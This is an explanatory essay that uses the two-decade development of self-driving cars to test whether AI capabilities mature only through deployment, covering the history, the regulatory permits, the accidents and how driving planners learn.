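# Self-driving cars as a test of whether AI capability depends on deployment

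## What does it mean for a capability to depend on deployment?

A self-driving car's computer detects its surroundings through cameras and other sensors, predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do, and steers, brakes and accelerates accordingly. Engineers have worked on such cars for more than two decades, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries paying passengers in American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Because they have taken so long to develop, self-driving cars have become a standard example in the debate over whether some AI abilities mature only through use in the world, and so only as fast as safety and regulation let that use grow.

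Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) popularized the argument in a short passage of *AI as Normal Technology* that compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules. In their account, both projects improved through much the same feedback loop. A better car could drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the car. This process took more than two decades for self-driving cars but only a few hours for AlphaZero (three, according to *Lab vs. Life*, Newman's essay on their argument, which both men read in draft). AlphaZero could play as many practice games in each round as its computers allowed, because a bad move harmed no one. A driving error can kill someone, so "safety considerations", as Narayanan and Kapoor put it, limited how much larger each round of driving could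 be than the one before.

They infer that this limits how fast applications can be developed, because product development has to wait for real use when errors have serious consequences and the task is hard to simulate. They add that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so the loop will have to run again in each sector, and perhaps in each organisation for complex tasks. This is one of several reasons they expect AI's large economic effects to take decades.

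Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if progress in AI methods, meaning general techniques such as large language models, sped up without limit, so a laboratory breakthrough alone would not refute it. They also accept that a system can learn to handle odd situations without engineers writing a rule by hand for each one. Narayanan explained this to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had read him differently, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation. He added that the learning "will often need to happen within real organizations doing real tasks". He said that strong transfer of skill from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. In slides for a talk, he put the thesis more bluntly, writing that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. His example is that self-driving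 took decades.

All this rests on what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, which they had explained a year earlier in *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024). A system that does a task correctly 90% of the time is capable of the task but not reliable at it, and the techniques that got it to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%. For example, a self-driving car that handles 999 of every 1,000 junctions properly and meets five junctions a mile will mishandle one about every 200 miles, which is good enough for an impressive demonstration but not for a taxi service.

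The two have since tried to measure the gap in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found only small gains in reliability over two years in which accuracy rose considerably. But the meaning of "reliability" had changed. In 2024 an unreliable system was one that failed too often. The 2026 metrics deliberately exclude the failure rate and measure whether failures recur under identical conditions, whether the system can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage results. Cars need reliability in both senses, but the self-driving argument depends on the older one. In a post about the paper, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They hold this view tentatively and concede that a straight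 line through their own data would bring agents to full reliability in three years.

### Levels, miles and rare situations

Arguments about how far self-driving cars have come usually use a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5, and Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a human remains the driver, watching the road and catching whatever the system misses. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and deals with problems itself, for instance by pulling on to the shoulder when a part fails, so nobody in the car has to stand ready. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, places Waymo's cars at Level 4.

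A Level 4 system drives itself only within its operating domain, the places, roads, speeds and weather for which its maker designed it or a regulator approved it. The domain is often more informative than the level. SAE International points out that Level 4 vehicles have existed for many decades as airport shuttles on enclosed courses. SAE also notes that a company may choose a narrow domain for business reasons, such as expected revenue, so the absence of driverless cars from a city does not prove that they could not drive there.

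The level also reflects what the maker designed the system to do, regardless of who is in the car, so a Level 4 prototype with a test driver at the wheel is still Level 4. Two other terms describe who is responsible on a given mile. On a supervised mile, the system drives while a human in the car is responsible and can take over. That human may be a paid test driver in a Level 4 prototype or a private owner using Level 2 assistance. On a driverless mile, no human in the car is responsible for the driving. Companies also call these miles "rider-only", "fully autonomous" or "unsupervised". Supervised miles are weaker evidence because, when a human takes over in time, nobody can be certain what the car would have done next.

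Most of the failures that remain in a good system come from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Engineers call one such situation an edge case. An example in SAE International's document is a police officer announcing over a loudspeaker that a particular stop sign should be ignored.

Rare failures take a long time to eliminate, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a car still fails in a thousand kinds of situation, each of which occurs once in ten million miles. The car then fails about once every 10,000 miles. A test of 100,000 miles will reveal about ten of these kinds of situation, and fixing all ten permanently will reduce the failure rate by one per cent.

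### Four kinds of dependence

A capability is deployment-dependent if it cannot reach its mature level until people have used the system in its real setting. People who say this about driving may mean quite different things. Cotra, summing up the speed limit for Narayanan, split the claim in two: developers have to wait for data to come in, and the public may be reluctant to act as test subjects while the system still has bugs. Splitting it into four is more useful.

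Learning dependence means that developers need real use to train the system. Pedestrians, for example, may step out more boldly in front of a car with an empty driver's seat. If they do, recordings from cars with human drivers will not contain this behaviour, and a system that has to learn it from real examples must get them from driverless cars.

Discovery dependence means that the failures come to light only through use. Newman recalls the Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot reserved for idling and honked at one another in the middle of the night, next to people's apartments. Engineers hardly need much training data to fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first, and it didn't appear until robotaxis had filled a parking lot.

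In proof dependence, people don't yet know how safe the car is. A car might be safer than a human driver on the day its engineers finish the software, but fatal crashes are so rare that nobody could know this that day. The car would have to drive a great many miles, without getting any better, before its record showed whether it was safer.

Permission dependence means that a developer has to complete one stage of use before an authority allows the next. California is the clearest case. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without a driver, and full deployment. Most companies must log at least 50,000 autonomous miles in the first step before starting the second. For light vehicles, the total required before driverless commercial service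 is at least 100,000 miles, according to Covington's briefing *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Automotive Fleet reports that the developer must also prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and its operation are safe.

Regulators can also withdraw permission. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

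We can distinguish learning, discovery, proof and permission by supposing that a car keeps driving after its software is frozen. The car learns nothing from the extra miles, and any new failures its engineers discover go unfixed. Yet its safety record keeps growing, and a regulator may open another road to it because of that record. Learning and discovery concern what the system can do, whereas proof and permission concern what other people know about it or allow it to do. California's ban, for example, did not make Waymo's cars any worse at freeway driving.

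Real events rarely divide this neatly. Within the same few weeks, engineers could learn of failures from the incidents behind that ban, outsiders gained evidence about safety, and a regulator withdrew a permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "safety considerations" could likewise refer to a company holding back because it cannot yet tell how safe its car is, or to a regulator restraining the company. They give regulation only a "small but helpful role" in the story of self-driving, which suggests they mean the companies' own caution at least as much as the permits.

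Still, these distinctions matter, because the need for proof or permission can slow the growth of the ability itself only by limiting learning or discovery. A regulator who caps driverless miles holds back a car's ability only if the car or its engineers would have learned something from those miles that supervised driving or simulation would not have taught them. Otherwise, the cap delays the service and costs the company money but does not reduce the car's ability. A twenty-year wait is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the car needed twenty years of learning. It could have been ready for some of that time but lacked a permit or proof that it was ready.

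### Ten times the miles, two years at a time

A made-up example shows how such a speed limit could hold no matter what happens in computing. Suppose a developer begins with a round of 10,000 miles, and each round without a serious failure allows it to drive ten times as many miles in the next. The next four rounds are then 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million miles. If each takes two years, including the driving, the analysis and the approval of the next step, the developer completes the 100-million-mile round eight years after finishing the first. Computers a thousand times faster would not shorten this schedule, because the calculation doesn't depend on their speed.

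In general, if *m* is the number of miles in the first round, *M* the number in the last, *g* the factor by which each round may exceed the one before and *t* the years per round, then

years = *t* × log(*M*/*m*) / log(*g*)

with the number of rounds, log(*M*/*m*) / log(*g*), rounded up to a whole one. A great deal hangs on *g*, which is roughly a measure of how bold everyone is prepared to be. If each round may only double the last, the same journey takes 14 rounds and 28 years. If each may be a hundred times larger, it takes two rounds and four years. A round that goes badly adds two years whatever *g* is, because the developer has to repeat it. For AlphaZero, *g* was as large as the hardware allowed and *t* was tiny.

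The example also fits the expectation that each tenfold gain in reliability takes about as much effort as the last. A round ten times larger reveals failures about ten times rarer and takes the same two years.

Nearly every assumption in this calculation is open to dispute. It assumes that caution and regulators set *g* and *t*. If immature software, costly sensors or a shortage of money set the pace for most of the two decades, the rounds describe the wrong bottleneck, and the history of the industry should show it. The calculation also assumes that all the miles are the developer's own and hard to come by. Whether that holds depends partly on how a driving system learns. The contrast between Waymo and Tesla is also relevant, since Tesla has built its approach on supervised miles that its customers drive. Finally, the calculation assumes that the miles must be driven on a road, which simulation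 puts in doubt.

Short-timeline forecasters, who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, ask whether a learner that needed less data could have skipped most of the *M* miles. Such a learner would reduce the *M* needed for learning, but not the *M* needed to prove safety, which depends on how rare serious crashes are and how sure people want to be. For that proof, 100 million miles may turn out to be far too many or far too few. The argument that discovering failures requires deployment assumes that each larger round exposes failures that the smaller ones could not, and the record of driverless cars operating without test drivers can confirm or refute this. Even if every assumption holds for cars, applying the result to AI that exists only as software requires the further assumption that mistakes there are just as serious and the work just as hard to simulate.

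## Why did driverless cars take two decades, and how much of that was regulation?

The calculation with tenfold rounds applies to self-driving cars only if caution and regulators were what limited progress, and for most of the two decades they probably weren't. Until about 2017, no company had a car it could sensibly send out empty in ordinary traffic, regardless of the law. Permit requirements later delayed Waymo by perhaps two or three years in California, and by much less in Arizona and Texas.

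### From the desert races to Waymo's present size

People usually count the two decades from March 2004, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, travelled a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a similar course, led by Stanford's entry, Stanley. *The attachments of 'autonomous' vehicles* (Tennant and Stilgoe, 2021), an interview study of the industry, quotes a veteran of the races who said the engineers came away believing that if they put enough intelligence into one car, "the replication costs are essentially zero".

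The desert courses had no traffic. DARPA added some in 2007, on a disused air base in California, where 11 vehicles had to obey the state's traffic laws among other robots and cars with human drivers. Six vehicles finished the course, which had no pedestrians or cyclists.

Google hired several of the leading engineers from the races and began its own project in 2009. The team set out to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over, and managed it in less than two years. So by 2010 Google had something that looked a lot like self-driving. In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The project became Waymo in 2016, and the company counts Mahan's trip as the first fully driverless ride on public roads.

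In 2017 Waymo took the test drivers out of some of its cars in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, Arizona. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. The service was small. Tennant and Stilgoe wrote in early 2021 that it covered most of the roads in a 50-square-mile area.

By May 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and covered more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities, according to the Chinese news report *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (凤凰网, 2026). It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing the total to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Others count 13, including *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), which counts metropolitan areas. The company then added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi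 coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, October 2026). Even without the three new cities, that brought its territory to roughly 1,650 square miles, more than thirty times what it was in 2021.

Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The national figure was more than half a million a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo had been aiming for a million a week by the end of the year.

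### The forecasts

Google and Tesla leaders expected all this much sooner. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. On a generous reading he was right, since Waymo began giving rides to selected Phoenix families in 2017, with a test driver in the car. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in a 2015 talk that his son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. A year later Urmson suggested the technology might be three years away in some places and thirty in others, which has proved much more accurate.

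In March 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars over two years, enough for a million trips a day. Eight years later it had about 3,000 cars of all models and hoped to reach a million trips a week.

The predictions of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, were off by more. Tennant and Stilgoe record that in 2015 he promised complete autonomy in about two years, and that in 2019 he told investors he felt "very confident" of robotaxis the next year. He acknowledged in 2019 that some places would withhold approval. But Texas and Arizona required no permit that could have stopped him in 2020, and Tesla didn't carry its first robotaxi passengers until June 2025, in Austin. Texas had almost no regulation of driverless cars, so regulation can't explain the five-year delay there.

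### Software that was not ready

Stanley, the winner in 2005, used lasers and a camera to find drivable ground. A city car also has to recognise a person half hidden behind a parked van and guess whether she is about to step out. The methods available when Google started were poor at this. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, failed on about 15% of the images in a standard recognition contest, compared with about 26% for its best rival. AlexNet used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on examples, and researchers soon applied the method to nearly everything involving cameras.

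Dmitri Dolgov, one of Waymo's leading engineers, said in 2018 that deep learning had cut the car's error rate in detecting pedestrians a hundredfold within months. The figure is the company's own. The network still needed labelled recordings from cars, but the improvement came from a new method that researchers had developed largely on photographs from the internet. Google had already been driving its cars for several years, and more driving with the old methods would hardly have produced the same improvement.

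The growth in miles also suggests that regulation was not the main constraint. Google's cars had driven 140,000 supervised miles by October 2010, and Waymo's had driven 20 million by January 2020, a tenfold increase roughly every four years. No regulator capped those miles, and a test driver sat in nearly every car, so Google could have driven many more by hiring more drivers. Presumably it didn't because its engineers already had enough to fix.

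Driverless mileage grew rapidly after 2020. Waymo had reported only about 65,000 driverless miles by September 2020. By August 2026 it was citing more than 220 million, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. That is a tenfold increase about every 20 months, close to the made-up schedule of ten times the miles every two years. The match doesn't establish what set the pace, since money or a shortage of cars could produce the same curve. But it suggests that the staged model, if it applies at all, applies to the last six years and explains little about the sixteen before them.

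### Two accidents

Immature software also contributed to the best-known death. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, so the software could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software finally recognised the emergency, it waited another second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. The test driver had been watching a video on her phone.

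Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the accident. Uber stopped testing everywhere for about nine months and sold its self-driving division in 2020. Waymo, the industry leader, kept driving in Arizona and began charging for rides there in December 2018.

An accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023 finished Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. A human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's other permitting agency, lists all three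 of Cruise's passenger permits as suspended in *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*.

The DMV's order applied only in California, so this isn't a clear case of regulation slowing the industry down. Cruise itself halted its driverless cars in Texas, Arizona and Florida two days later. It went back to supervised driving in some of those states in 2024 but never resumed driverless service in any of them. General Motors stopped funding robotaxis that December, after spending more than $10 billion.

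### Money, sensors and depots

General Motors blamed the time and money that a larger service would need, along with growing competition. Ford had reached a similar view in October 2022, when it and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company. Ford's chief executive said that profitable self-driving at scale was a long way off. Neither company was waiting for a permit. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could afford to lose money for fifteen years, and in 2024 Waymo raised another $5.6 billion from Alphabet and outside investors. Lack of money reduced the number of competitors, but it is a weak explanation for why Waymo took so long.

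Sensors and computers were expensive too. Stanley carried six processors in its boot. A top-of-the-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, cost about $75,000 in 2009, and Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the price by 90%. The hardware it presented in 2024 had 13 cameras, down from 29, and four lidars, down from five. These savings matter a great deal for a fleet of thousands but less for teaching cars to drive. At the 2009 price, lidars for 50 test cars would have cost $3.75 million, which is small compared with the pay of several hundred engineers.

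The supply of cars began to matter only once the software worked. Waymo's 2018 announcement shows that carmakers were willing to sell it far more vehicles than it could use. By 2026 the main worry was where to put them. According to 凤凰网, Waymo has to build charging stations, update its detailed maps, set up remote support and decide where cars will wait before it opens in a new area. 凤凰网 also cites reports of nearly 1,000 new Ojai vans in reserve in Arizona, which, if accurate, suggest that Waymo had more vans than its depots could support. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo opened the vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles that August. Hubbard adds that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, so better placement might also get more rides out of the cars it has.

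### The companies' own caution

In about 2013, Google had a system it could have sold that drove on freeways while the owner supervised. It lent cars with the system to employees and filmed the drivers, who trusted it far too quickly. One fell asleep. Google dropped the idea and decided to build only cars that needed no supervision. No regulator had asked for this, and it delayed Google's first commercial product by years.

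Arizona is the best place to look for Waymo's own caution, because the state required so little of the company. Waymo had cars without test drivers in Chandler in 2017 but waited three years before letting the general public ride in them. It began driverless freeway trips for employees in Phoenix in January 2024 and opened them to customers in November 2025. Arizona's government wasn't holding up either step. In 2026, Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway service for six weeks after videos showed its cars going astray in construction zones, Maxwell reports. When California ordered its cars off the freeways in November 2026, Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other states as well (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

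Some of this waiting must have been for better software, but an outsider can't easily tell that from waiting out of caution. Tennant and Stilgoe heard a joke in the industry that you can recognise a driverless car by the two people in the front. A company that keeps a test driver in the car may know that the car isn't good enough, or may not know whether it is.

### California's permits, step by step

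California's first testing rules, which the DMV adopted in 2014, were lenient. A company with $5 million of insurance could register 10 vehicles and 20 drivers for $150 (Autoblog, 2014). But the rules required somebody in the driver's seat, so Mahan's ride in Austin would have been illegal in California. The state didn't allow driverless tests until April 2018, and Waymo got the first permit that autumn (Billington, 2018, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*).

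A company in California now needs permission from two agencies. The DMV regulates the vehicle and how it drives, and issues the permits for the three steps from supervised testing to deployment. According to Sidley, California is the only state that makes developers log a set number of test miles, but the requirement of 50,000 miles per testing phase isn't large. Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would meet it in 25 days.

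Few companies nevertheless get as far as deployment. In March 2025, according to the California DMV, 30 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy. Of those three, only Waymo ran a robotaxi service. Mercedes-Benz had approval for a system that drives on freeways by day at up to 40 miles an hour, and Nuro had approval for speeds up to 35. Some of the other 27 may have been held up waiting for permits, but many were suppliers such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, for which running a taxi service was not an obvious goal.

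To carry the public, a developer also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousine firms and other competitors of taxis. According to CPUC (2024) guidance for applicants, the developer must first get the matching DMV permit and operate under it on California's roads for at least 30 days. It then applies for a charter carrier's permit, as a limousine firm would, and for a place in one of the commission's programmes. Rides in the pilot programmes must be free. To charge for driverless rides, the developer needs the DMV's deployment permit, a passenger safety plan and a formal request called an advice letter, which outsiders can protest against.

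The commission introduced these permits slowly. It authorised free pilot rides in May 2018 and paid service in November 2020, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Cruise got the first driverless pilot permit in June 2021, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Pilot Program to Test Driverless Rides* (2021). It got the first permit for paid driverless rides a year later. Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023.

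After that, each large expansion needs approval from both agencies again. The DMV first approves the wider operating domain, and the CPUC then approves an updated passenger safety plan. The dates of these requests, from the CPUC's status page and decision letters, give a rare direct measure of how long a permit takes.

| Request to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, first paid driverless service | Nov 5, 2021 | Jun 2, 2022 | 209 |
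| Waymo, first paid driverless service | Dec 12, 2022 | Aug 10, 2023 | 241 |
| Waymo, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula | Jan 19, 2024 | Mar 1, 2024 | 42 |
| Waymo, more of the Peninsula and San José | Mar 26, 2025 | May 19, 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo, 18 counties and the Ojai van | Jan 28, 2026 | Aug 14, 2026 | 198 |

Opposition does not explain the differences. Five local bodies, including Los Angeles's transport department and a taxi workers' group, protested against the 2024 request (CPUC, 2024), but the commission approved it in six weeks. Nobody protested against the 2025 request (CPUC, 2025), which took slightly longer.

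The 2026 expansion is the strongest evidence for the view that permits are the bottleneck. The DMV approved the wider domain on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's reply to the protests. Waymo then took 68 days to file with the CPUC. San Diego's transit agency and its taxi committee objected, and Waymo replied that they were trying to reopen questions the commission had already settled. The commission's staff asked for more information on how Waymo would keep unaccompanied minors out of its cars and what would happen to riders when something disrupted the service. Waymo answered on May 15, and the CPUC approved the expansion on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). At one point the review had been set to run longer, with a suspension through September 25, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026).

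Nearly nine months passed between the two approvals, and Waymo may have lost several months of driving in San Diego as a result. It opened there about two and a half weeks after the decision, first to people who had signed up and then, on October 14, to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The timing suggests that the cars were nearly ready when the approval came. But Waymo opened in Tampa on the same day as in San Diego, and Florida requires no comparable permit. In Sacramento, which the same decision covered, Maxwell reports that the company was still validating its technology. The approval also left the DMV's demand for a safety case in place, as The Mercury News (2026) noted.

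The new DMV rules also make it easier to impose partial restrictions. The department can now limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This gives the department an alternative to the total suspension that Cruise received.

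### Are lightly regulated places years ahead?

If permits had been the main limit, places that require few of them should be years ahead. American states offer a reasonable test because federal law leaves them so much room to differ. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicle equipment such as brakes and mirrors. Manufacturers certify their own compliance, and no federal agency examines how well a car drives before it goes on the road. The agency can order recalls and has required crash reports since 2021. A car without a steering wheel usually needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. In 2025 the agency began to speed up exemptions and revise standards that assume a human driver. According to Sidley, Congress was considering a bill in May 2026, the SELF-DRIVE Act, that would stop states from keeping out systems whose makers have a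 safety case.

Arizona welcomed testing by executive order in 2015, and since 2018 a company has mainly had to tell the state that its driverless cars comply with the law. The public could ride in driverless cars in Phoenix 20 months before Cruise charged its first driverless fares in San Francisco, and 34 months before Waymo did. But Waymo began driverless rides in San Francisco, for its own employees, only in March 2022, so just over 16 of those 34 months came after it was ready to run cars there without a driver. Phoenix also has wide, straight roads and very little rain, so it would have been a sensible place to start under any law.

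That lead didn't last. California has the most demanding permits of any American state, but it now supplies roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides, based on the state's September figure and the national one from November. This is presumably because San Francisco and Los Angeles have many people who will pay for a taxi.

Texas is harder to reconcile with the idea that permits were the bottleneck. A 2017 law let driverless cars operate there without a state permit and stopped cities from adding their own rules, which left almost no obstacle in state law to a Waymo taxi service in Austin. Waymo opened to the public there in March 2025, nearly eight years after that law and more than a year and a half after it began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. A 2025 law has since introduced a state authorisation.

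Trucks make a cleaner comparison, because California banned companies from testing self-driving vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads until April 2026. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that two trucking developers, Aurora and Kodiak, got the first test permits that August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed. According to Trucking Dive, they must complete a million miles over two testing phases before applying for commercial deployment. In Texas, Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in May 2025.

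The ban has therefore put California at least 15 months behind Texas, and probably several years by the time the testing is done. Regulation is clearly what limits driverless freight in California. But Texas legalised driverless vehicles almost eight years before a truck drove there without anyone at the wheel, because the trucks weren't ready.

Companies consider regulation when they choose where to operate. Trucking Dive reports that the industry's trade association names the South as a top area for expansion because of its state regulations. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls California's permitting notoriously slow. Both may be right about where a service opens first, but neither is much evidence of when the technology became good enough to open anywhere.

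### China and Europe

Chinese cities also approve driverless cars in stages, so the process there is not clearly faster than in America. In Beijing, officials let companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat before allowing them to remove the operator altogether. The difference is that many local governments in China want the industry and help to build it. Baidu, the Chinese search company, received permits for paid driverless rides in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, two months after Cruise's first such permit in San Francisco. By October 2025 Baidu was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week, a level that Waymo had reached that April.

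Driverless cars reached about the same stage under two very different permission systems within about half a year of each other. This doesn't settle whether the technology set the date in both, because Chinese companies started later, with the benefit of published research and engineers trained in Silicon Valley, and their cars are much cheaper. Friendly city governments may also have helped them catch up. Still, the comparison gives no sign that an eager government can bring driverless cars forward by a decade.

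Europe is clearly behind, and there the law has delayed even supervised driving. European countries generally require an authority to approve a vehicle's systems before sale. Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's supervised system in April 2026, under a United Nations regulation on driver assistance. In North America, where Tesla needed no such approval, anyone who bought the system could use it from late 2022. Dutch drivers waited almost three and a half years longer, and outsiders can't judge whether the wait made anyone safer, because the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Popa wrote in September that an EU-wide vote was due in October.

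The Dutch approval covers Level 2, with a human responsible throughout, so it did not permit driverless taxis. German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas since 2021, yet by 2025 the country still had only pilot projects. No German company had a finished robotaxi when the law changed, and European investors had put far less money into building one. Good public transport probably also made the business less attractive.

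### How much of the delay was regulation?

All these comparisons miss some possible effects of regulation. The same few companies operate in many of the places compared, with much the same software, so a delay in one place can slow progress in the others. If California's rules kept Waymo out of difficult streets in San Francisco, its cars in Phoenix may have improved more slowly too. Regulators may also be part of the reason companies are cautious in permissive states, since Uber's experience in Arizona showed how quickly a governor can end a programme.

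A rough upper limit on the direct delay from regulation is two and a half years, plus the DMV's own reviews, whose length is harder to establish. The CPUC spent 535 days in all on Waymo's four requests, and Waymo had driverless cars on the road in Arizona for about a year before it could test them in California. Not all of this time was lost, because Waymo kept driving under its existing permits while it waited and spent some of the time on its own paperwork. Nearly 17 years passed between the first desert race and the opening of the Phoenix service to the public, and six more have passed since. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that regulation played a small role therefore looks about right for cars, though it would be wrong for trucks in California.

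## How does a driving system learn, and must its data come from driverless cars?

Most of the two-decade wait was for better software, so the deployment argument depends a good deal on how the software improved. Published research suggests that the planner, the software that decides where the car goes next, can learn most of what it needs from recordings of people driving and from practice in simulation. Waymo disagrees but gives no measurements to support its view.

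### Copying human drivers

The simplest way to train a planner is imitation learning. Engineers record people driving, then show a neural network the road, the traffic lights and the recent movements of everyone nearby at each moment. The network outputs a path, and training adjusts the network until its paths resemble the ones people took. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as still the dominant way to train systems that turn sensor readings directly into driving plans. The data can come from people driving cars with good sensors, so imitation learning doesn't require driverless cars.

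Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any examples of a car a foot from the kerb and heading towards it. A network trained to copy them may end up in that position after steering slightly wrong for a second or two, and its next output is then little better than a guess.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly mistakes can compound when a network learns by imitation. Suppose the network makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in the kinds of situation that the human driver got into. Over *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as *T*²ε, rather than *T*ε, because one early mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. For a network that makes ten decisions a second for 30 seconds, with a mistake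 rate of one in 10,000, the worst case is 9 mistakes, compared with 0.03 if mistakes didn't compound. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the worst case. A car that recovers from small deviations will do much better than this, but plain imitation doesn't teach it to recover.

More recordings of good driving reduce ε but do not change the *T*². At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain imitation to handle complex driving. They trained a sturdier network, which was able to drive a real car, by altering the recorded paths to include cars slightly off course and by adding penalties for undesirable events such as collisions.

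Ross and colleagues had proposed a more general remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner drives, an expert records what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner trains again on the enlarged dataset. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to *T*, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless, but using it on a street requires letting a half-trained network drive.

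This gives learning dependence some support, since the data must come from the system's own driving and not from a person's. But the theory doesn't require the car to be driverless, because the system can do that driving with a test driver ready to take over, or in a simulator.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Drift also makes planners hard to test. An open-loop test compares the planner's path with the one the human took. The planner never moves the car, so every step starts from the human's recorded position and drift cannot appear. A closed-loop test lets the planner control the car, usually in simulation, so its actions affect where the car goes and how its surroundings react. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery among the things an open-loop test cannot measure. *Planning-Oriented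 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests also often penalise reasonable alternatives, such as waiting where the human chose to go.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite orders. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. A simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100 open-loop and 54 closed-loop. A hand-written rule for following the car ahead, more than twenty years old, scored 38 open-loop and 77 closed-loop. In one scenario, the learned planner chose the same lane as the human driver, but its small errors compounded until it left the road. The rule stayed on the road but got a poor open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human.

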